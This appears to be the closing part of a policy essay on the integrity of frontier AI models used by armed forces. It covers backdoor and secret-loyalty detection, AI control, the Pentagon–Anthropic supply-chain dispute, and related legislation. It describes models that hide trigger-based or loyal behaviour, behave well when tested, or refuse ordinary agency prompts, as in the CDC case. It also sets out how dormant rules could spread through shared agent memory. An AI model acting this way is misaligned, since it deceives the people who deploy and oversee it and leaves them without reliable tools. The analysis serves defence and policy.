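| Haselhorst and colleagues | Mostly about 7 billion | Rankings well above chance | No alarm threshold | Activations and a trusted model |
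| Jane Street's contest | 671 billion | 1 of 3 triggers | Several, not counted | Weights and the original model |
| Anthropic's auditing game | Undisclosed | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | Not measured | Weights and training data for the successful teams |

### Why secret loyalties are harder to find

Microsoft's scanner looks for a string that suddenly changes a model's answers, but a secret loyalty that operates all the time has no such string. It also has no fixed output, and each source the model omits or conclusion it softens could pass for ordinary judgement.

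Sun and colleagues' results show how much a detector depends on repetition. They trained 36 of their models to mention any member of a category, such as countries in Central America, instead of one fixed name. Even when the audit started with the right task, it detected only 17 of them. It caught 12 of those only because the poisoned examples happened to share some other word, such as "shiny", an accident that a careful attacker would avoid.

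A model with a secret loyalty might also behave well whenever it suspected a test. Banerjee and Aarne warn that bias becomes much harder to detect once a model can hide its intentions from evaluators. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes one possible response, which is to use reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. This requires the ability to train the model, and it would be harder with a model that was trying to conceal a loyalty.

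Opinions differ on how close this threat is. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time could not yet scheme on someone's behalf but might soon be able to. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* suggests a more immediate danger. A model can favour one actor under a private condition without scheming in every situation, and, as the title indicates, auditors who can only question the model may miss this loyalty.

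On either view, an attacker would have to instil the loyalty reliably. Even the much simpler content that Sun and colleagues tried to instil took firm hold in only about half of their models, though they used at most 50 poisoned examples in each. An insider who controls the later stages of training would have a much better chance than an outsider who can only plant data.

### Repair, red teams and monitoring

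Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors persisted most strongly in their largest models, which is a bad sign for repairing a frontier model by further training. Removing specific internal features is a more precise repair, but it can also fail. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch languages. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response, while switching off certain others suppressed the language switch. An engineer who removed only the feature that best detected the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working. A vendor with a clean earlier copy would do better to go back to it, even though that would lose all the training done since.

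A red team can attack a hosted model without access to its weights, but can test only a small share of the possible situations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists triggers such as the name of a tool, a set of permissions, or information that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't certify the same model in software that gives it tools and memory.

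An attacker could also leave the model untouched and plant a dormant rule in a memory that many agents share. Scanning the weights would not find the rule, and changing the model would not remove it. Agents that exchange messages could then pass it on. The same paper works through an example with two classes of agents. Each compromised agent infects, on average, fewer than one other agent of its own class, so the infection would die out in either class alone. Infection between the classes raises the combined rate to 1.092, and an infection can keep spreading at any rate above 1. Isolating the agents and restricting what they store cuts the rate to 0.381. These rates are assumptions, and the paper found no public case of the complete attack.

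Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. These exercises would test a vendor's filters and scanners more directly than searching for unknown backdoors, because the organisers would know what the tools should find.

Monitoring a model's actions works better than monitoring its words. A customer can log and limit an assistant's commands without seeing its weights. A model on an isolated network can't send secrets out, whatever its weights contain. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control. It focuses on blocking harmful behaviour, because nobody may ever be certain of a model's integrity.

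Slanted answers are much harder to catch. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) studies a small model that normally answers factual questions well. When a prompt begins with a trigger phrase, the model agrees with whatever the user suggests, even that Quito is the capital of Peru. If an intelligence assistant did this, an officer might never report it, because the answer would seem to confirm the officer's own hunch.

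### What developers say they do

Vendors hold the training data, the weights and the logs, so they have to carry out most of these checks. In February 2026 Microsoft stated that language models need integrity protection from development to deployment. It recommends several layers of defence, including a secure system for building and deploying models, red teams, and monitoring in service. It scans prominent models in its Foundry catalogue for malware, and says its backdoor scanner should be only one part of a wider defence.

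The malware scan looks for malicious code, so it would not find a backdoor in the weights. The rest of the statement is too general for a customer to judge the risk from an insider. It does not specify how many employees can alter the training data for Microsoft's own models, or whether a second person has to approve each change.

Other developers' measures have a similar gap, because they protect the finished model but not its training data. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, and Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to quantum-resistant cryptography.

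Banerjee and Aarne call for strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect insider threats at AI companies. They consider all the main approaches to AI integrity significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will get the necessary work funded. Their doubt seems justified, because a vendor loses nothing from a backdoor that stays dormant and could lose customers if it finds one.

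## Assurance when a vendor controls the model

How much an armed force can check depends largely on where the vendor's model runs. On a public cloud, the vendor runs the model on servers that also handle ordinary customers, and the force sends requests over a network. On a classified cloud, a cloud company runs a copy on a separate government network, often inside a larger platform that a defence contractor built. The force can also hold the weights itself, on computers at a base or aboard a ship.

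| Arrangement | Who can change the model | Who can see the weights | Who learns of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | The vendor, at any time | The vendor | The vendor, and the customer only if the vendor announces it or a test reveals it |
| Classified cloud | The vendor makes new versions, and the cloud company or contractor installs them | The vendor, and possibly the cloud company | The cloud company, and the force if installation needs its approval |
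| Weights held on site | The force and its contractors; the vendor only by supplying a new file | The force, unless the vendor has encrypted the file | The force, if it checks the hash |

These are typical arrangements, and a particular contract may differ.

On a public cloud, the vendor can replace the model overnight, change its standing instructions or adjust the filters that run beside it. An intelligence officer might notice only that the summaries read differently. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Anthropic's Claude refused some of its prompts, because the agency was using the general commercial version. Nobody had tampered with the model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

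The same order gives an unusually detailed account of how a frontier model runs on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic supplies a version called Claude Gov to the department or to a contractor. Once installed, the model stays the same, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud companies and the department test before approving. Much of this comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut.

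Such an arrangement protects the installed copy from later interference by the vendor, but not from hidden behaviour that the vendor, or an insider there, trained into the model beforehand.

Holding the weights gives a force the most control, because it can inspect the file and keep running a version it trusts after the vendor has replaced it. But a frontier vendor may refuse to hand over the weights, which are its most valuable property, or may encrypt them so that only approved hardware can load them. If they are encrypted, the force could confirm that it had the right file but could not inspect it. Holding the weights also makes the force's own engineers a possible source of tampering, since they can fine-tune or replace the model.

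A military that has the model file may still lack the legal right to modify it. The Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems in August 2025. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the department's dispute with Anthropic soon exposed a conflicted strategy.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. In early March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

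The department's reasons came largely from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

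Michael pointed to two episodes. By his account, Anthropic said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the restrictions. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which made Michael doubt whether the company would let its software keep working.

Anthropic replied that it had no backdoor or remote "kill switch". Its usage policy was only a contract term, which it could not enforce through the software. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and had offered to help the department move to another vendor.

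The government then shifted its argument to the risk from updates. On March 17 Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A second declaration the following week discussed only updates, and the government later told the court that live access was not its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic would secretly poison a future version of Claude to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgements. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes this as a concern about undisclosed guardrails.

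The later argument is technically stronger, because evidence that Anthropic can't reach a deployed model addresses the risk of live interference but not the risk of hidden behaviour in the next version. Its weakness is that it applies to every frontier vendor. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Changing suppliers therefore reduces the risk only if the new supplier is less likely to abuse its position, which no scan of a model can measure.

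An undisclosed guardrail would be a loss of integrity because the customer never authorised it, but a restriction disclosed in the contract is not. Such a restriction may still leave a force without a tool it needs.

### What the courts decided

The department had relied on two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts reviewed the designations.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on August 27. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacks, not a public position on contract terms. She found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a model, and noted that nothing in the record explained why the department's own tests would fail to find drift or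 hidden biases. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The department remained free to choose another vendor.

Lin also faulted the risk assessment. The department's regulations require one from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Michael said the research office had taken over such assessments for AI because of its expertise. Even so, a commander would have more reason to trust an assessment from someone who was not involved in the negotiations.

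The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the court applied a broader law from 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person's motive doesn't matter. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. The lack of a kill switch did not change the majority's view, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and the department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber".

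Anthropic's lawyer had argued at the hearing that the department could stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority decided that the defense secretary could make "a clean break" without first examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from neighbouring words such as "sabotage" that "manipulate" required deliberate subversion and deception, and that the law therefore did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions.

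The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Anthropic nevertheless argues that the two rulings conflict, and on October 13 it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, it says the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling too (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

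Neither court found that Anthropic had secretly altered a model in use, so the designation is not evidence that Claude was compromised. But a final victory for Anthropic would not rule out a compromise, because the courts did not examine Claude's weights.

### Legislation and government testing

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress had already told the Pentagon to deal with tampering. Section 1512 requires a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days. The policy must cover threats such as altered models and attacks through suppliers, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Section 1513 requires a framework of security requirements for AI that the department buys, including protections against insider threats, poisoned data and tampering. Neither section by itself entitles a commander to see a vendor's training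 records.

In July 2026, the House and Senate had separate versions of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes proposals for supply-chain risk frameworks and bans on certain sources. Both versions would also make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government use and modify technology for its own purposes. The Senate's version is narrower and doesn't address how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers or subcontractors. This gap could matter when a frontier model is supplied inside another company's platform, as Claude was to the Pentagon.

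A presidential memorandum in June pushed national-security agencies to move faster on AI and directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These relationships could improve model integrity if, for example, the FBI warned a vendor that a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit its engineers.

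The NSA has a key role in the government's new voluntary programme for testing models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. In August the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The NSA knows more than most customers about how foreign intelligence services attack software, but vendors can decline to join. Anthropic's auditing game also suggested that testers are less likely to find a model's hidden behaviour if they can only question it.

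### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want to make disclosure mandatory for the largest vendors. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet some other conditions.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The defense secretary issues the reporting rules | Within 180 days |
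| The company certifies that its information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| The company reports a national-security incident, such as theft of weights | Within 72 hours of discovering it |
| The company reports a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model | Within seven days of discovering that the issue is material |

Companies would have to describe their security measures and disclose who has access to the weights and to training. They would also have to report suspected incidents that affect a model's integrity and past cases of a model evading its safeguards. Information about access to training is probably the most valuable for integrity, because it would show how many people could plant a backdoor and whether any of them could do it alone.

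The deadlines run from discovery, so they are less strict than they look. If a vendor takes 200 days to discover that an insider poisoned its training data, the Pentagon might not learn of it until day 203. For vulnerabilities, the seven days start only when the company discovers that the issue is material, so a slow internal debate could delay the report. A vendor with an eight-week release cycle would also release one or two new versions between certifications.

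The $100 million threshold would spare small companies a heavy burden. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier companies, so the bill is aimed at vendors of that size. But a firm that labels pictures for a drone's detector could damage that detector as much as a large vendor could, and it would probably fall below the threshold. The reports would also go to the Pentagon, so a power company that used the same model might not be told anything.

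### What vendor incidents reveal

Two security incidents were widely reported in October 2026, but neither established whether anyone's models were sound. In one, the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer, alleging that they had hidden a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The defence asked the public to withhold judgement, according to Bot Mutiny, and the engineer later pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026).

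The same month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports both accounts.

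Both incidents mainly concern confidentiality, and neither produced public evidence of tampering. The companies' assurances about weights are useful for assessing theft, but they don't rule out poisoned training data. To judge a model's integrity after an incident, a customer would need to know which systems the intruder could write to, how long the access lasted, and which model versions the vendor trained in that time. The vendor could then compare its data and weights with trusted copies from before the intrusion.

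The incidents show that an insider or a supplier's software can be a way into a frontier company. They are not enough to judge whether OpenAI or Anthropic is less secure than its rivals, because a company that reports no incidents may have failed to notice them.

### Disclosure, secrecy and speed

Vendors have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A list of everyone who can alter a frontier model's training would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to recruit. Details of an unfixed weakness would help attackers, and details of the training data would help competitors. Confidential reports to the government avoid most of these problems, though the government's files on every major vendor would then be a valuable target for spies.

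A commander needs only a small part of that file. A useful notice would list the exact version in use, any changes since the version testers approved, and any open incident that affects the unit's work. Power companies and allied forces that rely on the same model need a similar notice, and a vendor could probably send one without revealing how to attack the model.

Checks also take time, and the harm from waiting is easier to estimate than the benefit. Suppose an intelligence cell receives ten important items a day. Its current assistant misses 8 percent of them, and a new version misses 4 percent. Over a ten-week test, the cell would miss about 28 more items than it would with the new version. The harm the test prevents can't be estimated as precisely, because nobody knows how likely the new version is to be compromised. A manager under orders to move faster may therefore give too much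 weight to the missed items.

A force could limit this drawback by using a new version immediately for office work that somebody checks, while keeping the tested version for targeting and intelligence. The vendor would have to keep both versions running, so the contract should specify for how long. It should also require notice before any change and give the force the right to test each version before relying on it.

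Heavy penalties may make vendors less candid, because a vendor that expects to lose all its defence work if it admits a limitation or an incident has a reason to keep quiet. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings. The Pentagon's concern is also reasonable, because people could die if a supplier objects during an operation. The two sides could settle much of this in advance by agreeing on what the vendor may restrict and how much notice it must give before withdrawing a model.

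An armed force also needs a practical way to leave a vendor. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for removing Anthropic's products. A unit with a second vendor's model already tested and ready could switch much sooner, and would face less pressure to accept a replacement that nobody had properly checked.
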